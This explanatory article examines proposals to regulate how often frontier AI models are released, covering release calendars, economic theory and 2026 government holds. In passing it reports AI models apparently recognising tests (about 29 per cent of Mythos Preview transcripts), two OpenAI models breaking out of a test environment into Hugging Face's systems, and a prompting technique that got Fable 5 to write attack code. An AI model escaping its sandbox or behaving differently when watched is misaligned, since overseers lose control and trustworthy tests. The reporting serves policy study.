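# Regulating the pace of frontier AI model releases

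## What it means to regulate the pace of releases

Regulating the pace of AI releases means setting rules on when, or how often, developers may release new frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most AI laws, and most proposals for new ones, instead cover what a model may do, which tests its developer must run, and what the developer must disclose. Medicines and financial products have been subject to timing rules for decades. Support for such rules in AI long came from campaigners and academics, until senior people at the leading companies took up a version of the idea in the summer of 2026.

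### From a training run to a public release

Developers make a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions as an assistant and to get better at particular kinds of work, such as coding. Improvements increasingly come from the second stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international team of more than 30 people. A developer can therefore make a model noticeably stronger without starting a new one, and a rule that counts "new models" can miss the improvement.

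During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and tests them. Staff can start using an early checkpoint while training continues. This is internal use, which means a developer's own use of a model, including for research on the next one, whether or not the public has it. The developer may then give limited access to chosen outside partners. Public release comes last, if at all, and means that outside customers get the model through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers that training has set, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them the way it can switch off an app.

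Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model) in April 2026, illustrates the stages. Early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability, and for the first time the company held a model back from wide internal use, for 24 hours, while a small group examined it. Internal use began on 24 February. On 7 April, according to the chronology in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic told the public what the model could do, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Ordinary customers first got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fifteen weeks after the company's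 staff began using such models. The internal–public gap is the distance, measured in capability or in months, between the best model a developer uses itself and the best it offers the public.

The June launch consisted of two releases of the same underlying model. Fable 5, with safeguards, went to everyone, and Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes.

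A timing rule must specify which event starts the waiting period and which event it delays. At least four events from training to release could start that period.

| The clock starts at | What the rule could delay | Who can see the date |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a training run | The model's use in building its successor | The developer |
| First internal use | Access for partners or the public | The developer, if there is a clear date at all |
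| First access for outside partners | Release to everyone else | The developer and its partners |
| Public release | The same developer's next public release | Anyone |

The last column matters a good deal in practice. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed the European Union's rules, new laws in California and New York, and one federal bill, and found that most obligations begin when a model leaves the company. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before making a new frontier model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers send the state a confidential summary every quarter and must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid non-compliant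 deployment, but "deploy" there means giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stayed in-house. The EU's AI Act may reach further because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but that reading is untested.

Kwon and Casper also point out that internal use may have no clear start date. A model can move gradually from experiments into daily work while engineers keep training it on the company's own code, give it more permissions and split it into variants. Developers announce the date of a public release, but a legislator who wants to regulate when internal use begins has to define a starting event and find a way to learn that it has happened.

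### Pace rules and content rules

A pace rule governs when or how often something may happen, whatever the model is like, such as "No developer may make more than one major public release every six months." A content rule governs what a model may do, what its developer must test it for, or which safeguards it must have. An example is "No developer may release a model before testing whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon."

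The pace rule delays even a harmless model, such as a better translator, that the content rule would allow out as soon as its tests finished, and it permits a dangerous model once the six months are up. Its advantage is that a regulator can enforce it with two dates and a definition of "major", while a content rule is only as good as the tests behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reliable testing before deployment as harder than it was, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, it found signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite that the model was treating the situation as a possible test.

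Rules on the pace of releases take a few forms. A minimum interval is the shortest time allowed between two major public releases by one developer, and it can also be written as a cap on releases per year. A waiting period bars a developer from using a model to improve later models for a fixed time after training. A release hold is a decision by a government or the developer to delay a particular release.

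Holds can combine the two kinds of rule. When a company or a government holds a model until it passes certain tests, it delays the release, but nobody can say in advance for how long. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, describes it as a voluntary pledge to halt a model's development at the highest risk level until adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview had a fixed length, but research leaders also had to review the findings before staff could use the model in their coding tools. A developer can also adopt stricter safeguards so that it can release a model sooner. Anthropic wrote in June that it had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, to release the model both safely and quickly.

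One way to classify a mixed measure is by what would end the delay. It is a pace rule if the delay ends on a set date, and a content rule if the delay ends with a test result, even though the testing takes time.

### What the extra time is for

Supporters of pace rules give two main reasons. One is that the rules allow time for safety work, such as testing the model, protecting its weights from theft and repairing software it could be used to attack. For example, the partners-only period for Mythos Preview gave maintainers of operating systems and browsers a head start on anyone who might exploit the same flaws.

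During the same model's 24-hour hold, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour came to light later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic attributed this partly to the short window, which pushed the team to focus on blatant failures. It also found that its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, that the worst behaviour was rare, and that a small test group could not reproduce the variety of real use. A longer hold would have eased the time pressure and perhaps helped the team catch rare behaviour, but it would have done little to make the auditor's sessions more realistic or the test group's use more varied.

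The main doubt about this reason is that extra months protect people only if safety researchers use them to reduce risk. Gan (2026) stresses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how effectively they do so.

The other reason is to give society time to adapt. Legislatures, courts and schools work on schedules of terms and years, and an employer that reorganises a department around one model may see a much stronger one released before staff are retrained. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, make a version of this argument using economic theory. They distinguish learning by waiting, where time reveals a technology's dangers, from learning by doing, where wider use or further development reveals them. Their economic model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping later.

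They find that a cap on how fast the technology may grow, adjusted as news comes in, gives society the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately knows and however much it stands to gain. Roughly, a firm that goes slower than the cap does so because bad news might come, and that caution can only help everyone else. The assumption of irreversibility fits downloadable weights better than it fits an app.

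The main doubt about delaying releases is that people learn what a technology does partly by using it, so a delay also postpones some of the learning it was supposed to allow time for.

The two reasons call for different timing rules. Schools and employers first encounter a model when it goes on sale, so an interval between public releases gives them time to adapt. But a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it is already running before any rule on public releases takes effect. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

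### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first widely known call for a pace rule in AI was aimed at training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which AI companies did not adopt. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 initial signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The request was narrower than much of the argument about it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. Other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The institute suggested measuring size by the total computation in a training run. It hoped the companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed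 more safely, and admitted that the other measures it wanted would take longer.

In late 2025 the same institute issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no fixed length in months, but would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. More than 50,000 people endorsed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

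*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July, this time signed by people who worked at the companies concerned. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued in September for slowing capability gains.

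The signatories want the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI models building more capable AI models. When those new models go on to build even more capable ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The signatories believe their companies may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

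The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they want the ability to pause later rather than a pause now. They also did not ask for any limit on releases, which they mention only in a passing reference to existing work on monitoring them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the following week, likewise takes "pacing" to mean moderating when companies develop AIs above a given capability. A government could grant the workers' whole request without limiting how often companies release models. A cap on releases, meanwhile, would still let companies run automated research internally at full speed.

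The signatories turned to government because each company can slow only itself, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out. A company that stopped alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument that week. Two OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had paused training in response. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said, as Nolan reported, so that society has time to "harden around these new capability levels". On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and, according to Axios, that it had helped shape the statement's wording. Semafor contrasted OpenAI's and Anthropic's support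 for the statement with the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions. Altman's remarks and the statement were both about the speed of development, and neither included a proposal for how often a company may release a model.

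## A fixed calendar for public releases

In July 2026 the technology writer Grant Harvey proposed limiting how often AI companies release major new models. Each developer would release two major generations a year, or at most one a quarter. Companies would announce their release windows in advance, test new models publicly for longer and keep supporting old ones. Harvey wanted the companies to agree to this among themselves, without a law.

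A month earlier, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had suggested a gentler start. Companies would agree on a minimum interval between frontier releases by the same developer. They would delay their next release by two weeks, then lengthen the interval by about two weeks after each qualifying release, up to a negotiated ceiling of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. They would use the extra time for outside testing and for publishing summaries of each model's risks.

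The author borrows this "phased slowdown" from arms control. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave both sides seven years to meet its limits. The author thinks rivals accept gradual limits on everyone more readily than a sudden stop. No company gives up much at any one step, and if one cheats, the others can shorten the intervals between their releases again.

Small steps take a long time to add up, though. The author estimates that frontier releases now come every four to six weeks. A company starting at four weeks would reach a 12-week interval after four releases, about eight months into the agreement, and a 24-week interval after ten releases, nearly three years in.

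Outsiders could check either agreement from public release dates, provided everyone agreed on which releases count.

### One company's pace and the industry's

Harvey counts 20 launch events in 2023 and 62 in 2025. The standard research source, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), seems to contradict this. It uses the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models, in which the yearly total fell.

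| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Launch events | 20 | – | 62 |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models, including some from universities | 119 | 98 | 95 |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies | 8 | 12 | 24 |

Epoch's database is a poor guide to how often customers face a new flagship product. Epoch's staff pick models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the database is not a census. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) comes closer by counting only flagship releases. Its totals are much lower than Harvey's, but they also triple between 2023 and 2025, and it lists another 23 releases in the first half of 2026. The average gap between one flagship release and the next, from any of the seven companies, shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026.

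Much of that acceleration comes from more companies releasing models. Segreto's figures for individual companies show a less sharp but still steep acceleration. Anthropic's average gap between releases was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35. Segreto adds that some of the latest drop came from companies shipping improvements as they were ready instead of saving them for a yearly flagship, a change they can make only once.

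The lead also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 remained the most capable public model for 352 days after its release in March 2023. But between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place in turn, staying there for a median of about seven weeks. Some of their leads were smaller than the margin of error, so the true turnover is somewhat slower.

Harvey's limit would apply to each company separately, but the public sees the releases of all of them. If each of Segreto's seven companies released two major models a year, a new one would still come out every 26 days on average, close to the pace of 2024. Under the looser version of the proposal, which allows each company one a quarter, a new one would come out every 13 days, slightly faster than in 2025. That version would therefore take the industry back about a year, provided no new company joined.

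### Larger steps at the same speed

The effect of an interval between releases depends on how fast models improve. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly 1.2 points a month.

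Suppose a company's best internal model improves by g points a month, the company is allowed one major release every T months, and testing takes d months. On release day, the public gets the model that was the company's best d months earlier. Just before the next release, that model is d + T months behind the company's best. The public's average lag over the cycle is therefore d + T/2 months. Each new release is gT points better than the last.

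With g at the current rate and one month of testing, the results are as follows.

| Interval between releases | Size of each step | Average lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, about the present pace at Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.2 points | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 7 points | 4 months | 7 months |

Going from monthly to half-yearly releases adds two and a half months to the average lag and makes each step six times as large. A seven-point step makes the tasks a model can manage about 2.6 times as long, by the rule of thumb from the index's launch. Each extra month of testing adds a month to the lag but does not change the size of the steps.

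The interval T does not affect the long-run rate at which the best public model improves. Over five years, that model gains 70 points whether it improves in sixty small steps or ten large ones. The cap delays each level of capability by a few months, and this delay does not grow over time.

OpenAI's releases illustrate how a fixed calendar would work. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has 150 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions released together on 9 July 2026, has 161. OpenAI made five other numbered releases in between. If OpenAI had developed the same models under a six-month rule, its customers would have kept GPT-5 until February 2026, gained about six points with GPT-5.3 Codex, and then waited until August for about five more. Their total gain over the year would still have been 11 points.

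Competition makes the steps smaller and the lag shorter. If three equally good companies each release every six months, two months apart, a customer who always switches to the newest model gets a step of 2.3 points every two months and trails the laboratories by an average of two months instead of four. In general, with n matched companies releasing in turn, the lag is d + T/(2n). If they all released in the same two windows each year, the public would get the full seven-point step every six months. An agreement on announced windows therefore has to specify whether companies share the same windows. Shared windows would give schools and employers more predictable dates, but also larger shocks than staggered releases would.

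A fixed interval between releases also doesn't keep the size of each step constant. Before September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived, the top score on the index rose by about 6 points a year. A six-month rule would have produced steps of about three points then, and would produce steps of about seven points now. To keep the steps the same size, negotiators would have to shorten the interval as progress sped up, which is the opposite of what most people who want a slower pace have in mind. The index is also only a rough guide to what users notice. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose correctness is hard to check may not have sped up as much as the headline scores suggest.

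All this assumes that the rule leaves g unchanged, but g might fall. A company that has to delay selling its best model collects less money for the next training run and learns less from how customers use the model. If a six-month rule cut growth by a tenth, public models would be 2.8 points lower after two years, on top of the fixed lag, and the shortfall would keep growing. This side effect would be the calendar's main benefit for anyone who wants slower development, not just later releases.

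It is unclear how much revenue companies would lose under a fixed calendar. Segreto expects a company that slows alone to lose business to its rivals within a quarter, but a shared calendar removes much of that danger. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), 84 per cent of tokens (the units of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, go to models that are not state of the art. Those customers would probably hardly notice a delay at the frontier. But the models carrying most of that traffic cost about 2.5 per cent of what Claude Fable 5 does. If the other 16 per cent of tokens all sold at Fable 5's price, they would bring in more than seven times as much money as the rest. Delaying the newest models could therefore reduce revenue far more than their share of use suggests.

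The rule might even speed up development a little. A launch takes engineers, testers and computing power, and a company with two launches a year instead of twelve could shift some of them to research.

### What counts as a major release

The LessWrong post defines a frontier release as the first public deployment of a model above agreed thresholds of capability or computing power, and exempts minor updates and patches. Whether this definition works depends on the thresholds, and every obvious way of setting them leaves a loophole.

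Version numbers are the easiest test to apply for a cap on new "generations", but they are also the easiest to evade, because a company would stop moving to the next whole number. The releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 together added 8.7 points, more than half a year's progress at the current rate. A cap based on the first digit would have stopped none of them, since all their version numbers began with 5.

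Counting by product line doesn't work well either. Between 28 May and 24 July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A regulator could count the last three as one generation because they share a version number, but a company could then spread a generation's models over the whole year, each a little stronger than the one before.

A threshold on computing power looks more objective and would catch very large new training runs, but it would miss improvements from post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, 25 days later. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. That gain is almost half a year's progress, made in less than a month without a new pretraining run. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by having it use more computing power on each answer.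 GPT-5.5 Pro works this way and scores three points higher than GPT-5.5.

The remaining option is to define a major release by its capability, measured on an index. A release could count as major if it scores more than, for instance, three points above the company's last major release. The comparison should be with the last major release, not the last update, because otherwise a company could keep releasing updates that each gain 2.9 points. This rule lets each developer release small improvements between windows. With a three-point allowance and a six-month interval, the jump at each window shrinks from seven points to about four.

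Measurement is the exemption's weak point. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, which is wider than a three-point threshold. Epoch needs results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, and old scores can shift when new data come in. Some of the results come from developers, who would have a reason to make a model look weak so that it qualifies. A specialised model can also get a low general score while being very good at breaking into computer systems, so the exemption could cover the kind of release that worries people most.

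Even analysts with nothing at stake disagree about what counts as a major release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) excludes point releases so as not to reward inflated version numbers, yet it counts GPT-5.5 as a major release. It counts six major releases from Anthropic in the year to June 2026, while Segreto's average gap of 29 days implies more than twelve a year. A limit of four a year would therefore cut Anthropic's releases by a third on SwiftAlerts' count and by two-thirds on Segreto's. SwiftAlerts also counts no frontier release from Meta in that year, although Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, at 152.6 points, well above GPT-5.

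An agreement between companies would need someone to settle such cases quickly and publicly before a launch. Open testing makes the problem worse. If anyone can sign up for a three-month preview, the public already has the model, and the official release date means little. If the preview counts as the release, the company has to do its real testing privately beforehand. Harvey's plan combines longer open testing with fewer releases at once, so it needs a limit on how many people can join the test.

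### The case for frequent small releases

OpenAI has long defended nearly the opposite policy, which it calls iterative deployment. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that a series of gradually stronger systems gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is coming, and lets the developer find out what goes wrong while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI has a financial interest in this conclusion because it earns money from each release, but the argument is serious, and the arithmetic above supports part of it, since frequent releases keep each step small.

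OpenAI's best-known early experiment in careful release was with the text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

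GPT-2 is only a partial precedent for slower releases. OpenAI set no dates in advance, and it released a single finished model in larger and larger versions over nine months. The public therefore gradually caught up with the laboratory, whereas under a fixed calendar it falls further behind until each release day. Students also reproduced GPT-2 in about six months, even in 2019, which shows how little one developer's delay achieves once others can reproduce the work.

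Whether small steps are better depends on the burden each release places on the people it affects. Part of that burden, F, is the same whatever the size of the step. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records, for example, has to re-test its software each time the model changes. The rest comes from surprise, and may grow faster than the step itself, since one large jump can upset several plans at once. If releases come every T months and capability grows by g per month, each step has size gT. Suppose the burden from surprise grows with the square of the step, so that it is h(gT)² per release for some constant h. The total burden per month is then F/T + hg²T, which is lowest when T = √(F/h)/g.

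At that interval, every step has the same size, √(F/h), however fast models improve. If progress doubles in speed, the best interval halves. So if the harm from surprise grows faster than the size of the step, the case for iterative deployment gets stronger as progress speeds up. If the harm grows only in proportion to the step, its monthly total doesn't depend on the interval. A calendar can then reduce only the fixed cost F, which favors longer intervals. Nobody has measured F or h, and they surely differ between a hospital and a student.

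Current practice is already close to what OpenAI recommends. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps between leading models as faster but smaller than in the days of GPT-4 or the first reasoning models. This has not yet persuaded the people who want a slower pace, perhaps because small steps reduce the shock of each release without reducing how much changes in a year.

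### Gradual adoption in economic theory

The best-known economic argument for going slowly comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). The paper is about adoption, meaning how many parts of the economy use a new technology at a given time.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector can use an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N, which grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to Q_N, so a more capable technology does more harm. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

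A planner who cares about the whole economy should let a sector adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains today, where α measures how well the new technology suits it. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the lost output and the lasting damage, with δ for the harm in that sector, ρ for the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N for the two technologies' growth rates. Since δ differs between sectors, the planner starts with those where misuse would do least harm and adds the others as confidence grows. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up later.

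When damages are large, adoption should be slower if the new technology grows faster. The potential damage also grows faster, and with so much growth still to come, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. In an illustration with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. When damages are small relative to output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

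Private firms move too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on use and a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while firms in other sectors choose freely. They prove that some version of this rule improves on leaving firms alone whenever firms do not bear the full damage.

This gives little support for spacing out releases, because the planner controls which sectors use the technology, not how good it is. A release calendar instead holds back the newest model from everyone, translators and power-grid operators alike, and leaves them all free to use the previous one for anything. A six-month pause between releases would also give the planner almost no new information. With the numbers in the illustration, six months without a disaster lower the belief that one is coming from 20 per cent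 to 19.6, and after twenty years without one it would still be above 8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however many sectors are using the technology. Defenders of iterative deployment would dispute this assumption first. Acemoglu and Lensman find it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they call learning from early use an important subject for later work and say that it might justify experiments in a few sectors. Their conclusions support temporarily keeping AI out of particular high-risk uses much more strongly than they support limiting launches. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is closer to a pace rule, but it caps the growth of the technology itself, which a release calendar does not limit.

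### Whether people are falling behind

Harvey also argues that society needs time to adapt. This argument would be weak if people took up new models as fast as companies released them, or if they ignored them, but the evidence lies between these extremes. Generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by Stark Insider (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026 counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems, but estimates that adoption remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

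People can start using a chatbot quickly, but changing how a firm or a court works takes much longer. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capabilities. Segreto expects the same in business, where data access, permissions, trust and inertia delay adoption for years after a model can do the work.

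If most organisations are slow to adopt new models, a calendar that delays the average public model by two and a half months will make little difference to them. A company that reconsiders its software every eighteen months already skips most releases. Under the calendar it would skip fewer, but it would still reorganise every eighteen months. Slow adoption weakens both the case for a release cap and the objection that a cap would cost the economy a great deal.

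Some users do adopt new models at once. Four out of five university students use generative AI for coursework, according to the same Stanford figures, and a student can switch to a better model on the evening it appears. So can someone who writes fraudulent emails. Fixed release windows between terms would be a real help to universities, which could settle their examination rules knowing that no major model would arrive before the exams. The windows would help less against fraud, because a bank benefits from the time between releases only if it can prepare for the next model, which requires early access or at least a good description of that model.

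Organisations that are slow to change have a more immediate worry about losing the model they have just finished building on. When a developer retires a model, its customers must move to a new one, ready or not, and test everything again. Harvey's plan to keep old models in service deals with this directly. If a developer promised to run each major model for two years, for example, a hospital or a court could choose how often to change models. The developer could do this without slowing its releases or asking its competitors to agree, but it would have to keep part of its computing power for models that fewer and fewer people used.

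## Releases held back by government in 2026 and the bills before Congress

Delays to American releases in 2026 were decided one model at a time, whereas a release calendar would need rival companies to agree on dates. In the spring, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to general customers. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two newer models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

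| Model | Who had to wait | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who decided, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | Everyone outside Project Glasswing | 7 April to 9 June | 9 weeks | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Commerce Department, export controls |
| Mythos 5 | The first US partners to regain access | 12 to 26 June | 14 days | Commerce Department, export controls |
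| GPT-5.6 | All but a few approved customers | Late June to 9 July | About two weeks | OpenAI, at the government's request |

### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave only partners access to Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. Everyone else got access to a model of that class nine weeks later.

Anthropic used part of the wait to build safeguards. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams, according to its paper *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams then spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole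 class of forbidden behaviour.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern.

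The government used export controls. Providing a controlled technology to a foreigner abroad counts as an export and requires a federal licence, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. American rules treat showing the technology to a foreigner inside the country in much the same way, as a "deemed export". An official who wants a model offline can therefore restrict foreigners' access to it, because the company can't tell which customers are foreign and would have to cut off everyone.

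The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers and had little to do with nationality. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic reviewed the report and tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and the tasks, so others with the report could check it. The government did not publish its own assessment.

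During the 19 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the hold improved them only modestly, while leaving users without the model for nearly three weeks and programmers with a lasting nuisance.

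The government described the episode as cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that its work with officials had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and reported by Fortune (2026). When the controls ended on 30 June, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is how an official would describe granting a licence. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals, the only thing the order had restricted.

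OpenAI's case left much less of a public record. Axios reported that in the last full week of June the company gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. General release followed on 9 July. Because this was a request, there is no order to publish or challenge, and outsiders can't easily tell what officials did during the two weeks before general release.

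### A voluntary framework that nobody outside could read

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. The order states that it creates no new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft after inviting AI executives to attend.

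The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers would deal with the government before a release. Officials would get access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that gave officials access two days before release would still fit the description, so the framework would not impose a waiting period. The order's disclaimer does not legally contradict the Fable letter, because it states only that the order itself creates no new licensing requirement, and export controls already existed.

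Participation was less voluntary in practice than the order's wording suggested. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, refers to "mandatory implications" in its subtitle. After losing its best product for 19 days in the Fable episode, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff to help test them, computing power, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic described much of this as an extension of existing work, but the loss had also given it good reason to volunteer.

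The administration produced a framework for the August deadline but had still not released it on 13 October, more than ten weeks later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*. This left it unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether a company could also share a model with foreign governments. Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger federal rules, had used the same phrase in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* for the combined effect of the Mythos restrictions and the GPT-5.6 request.

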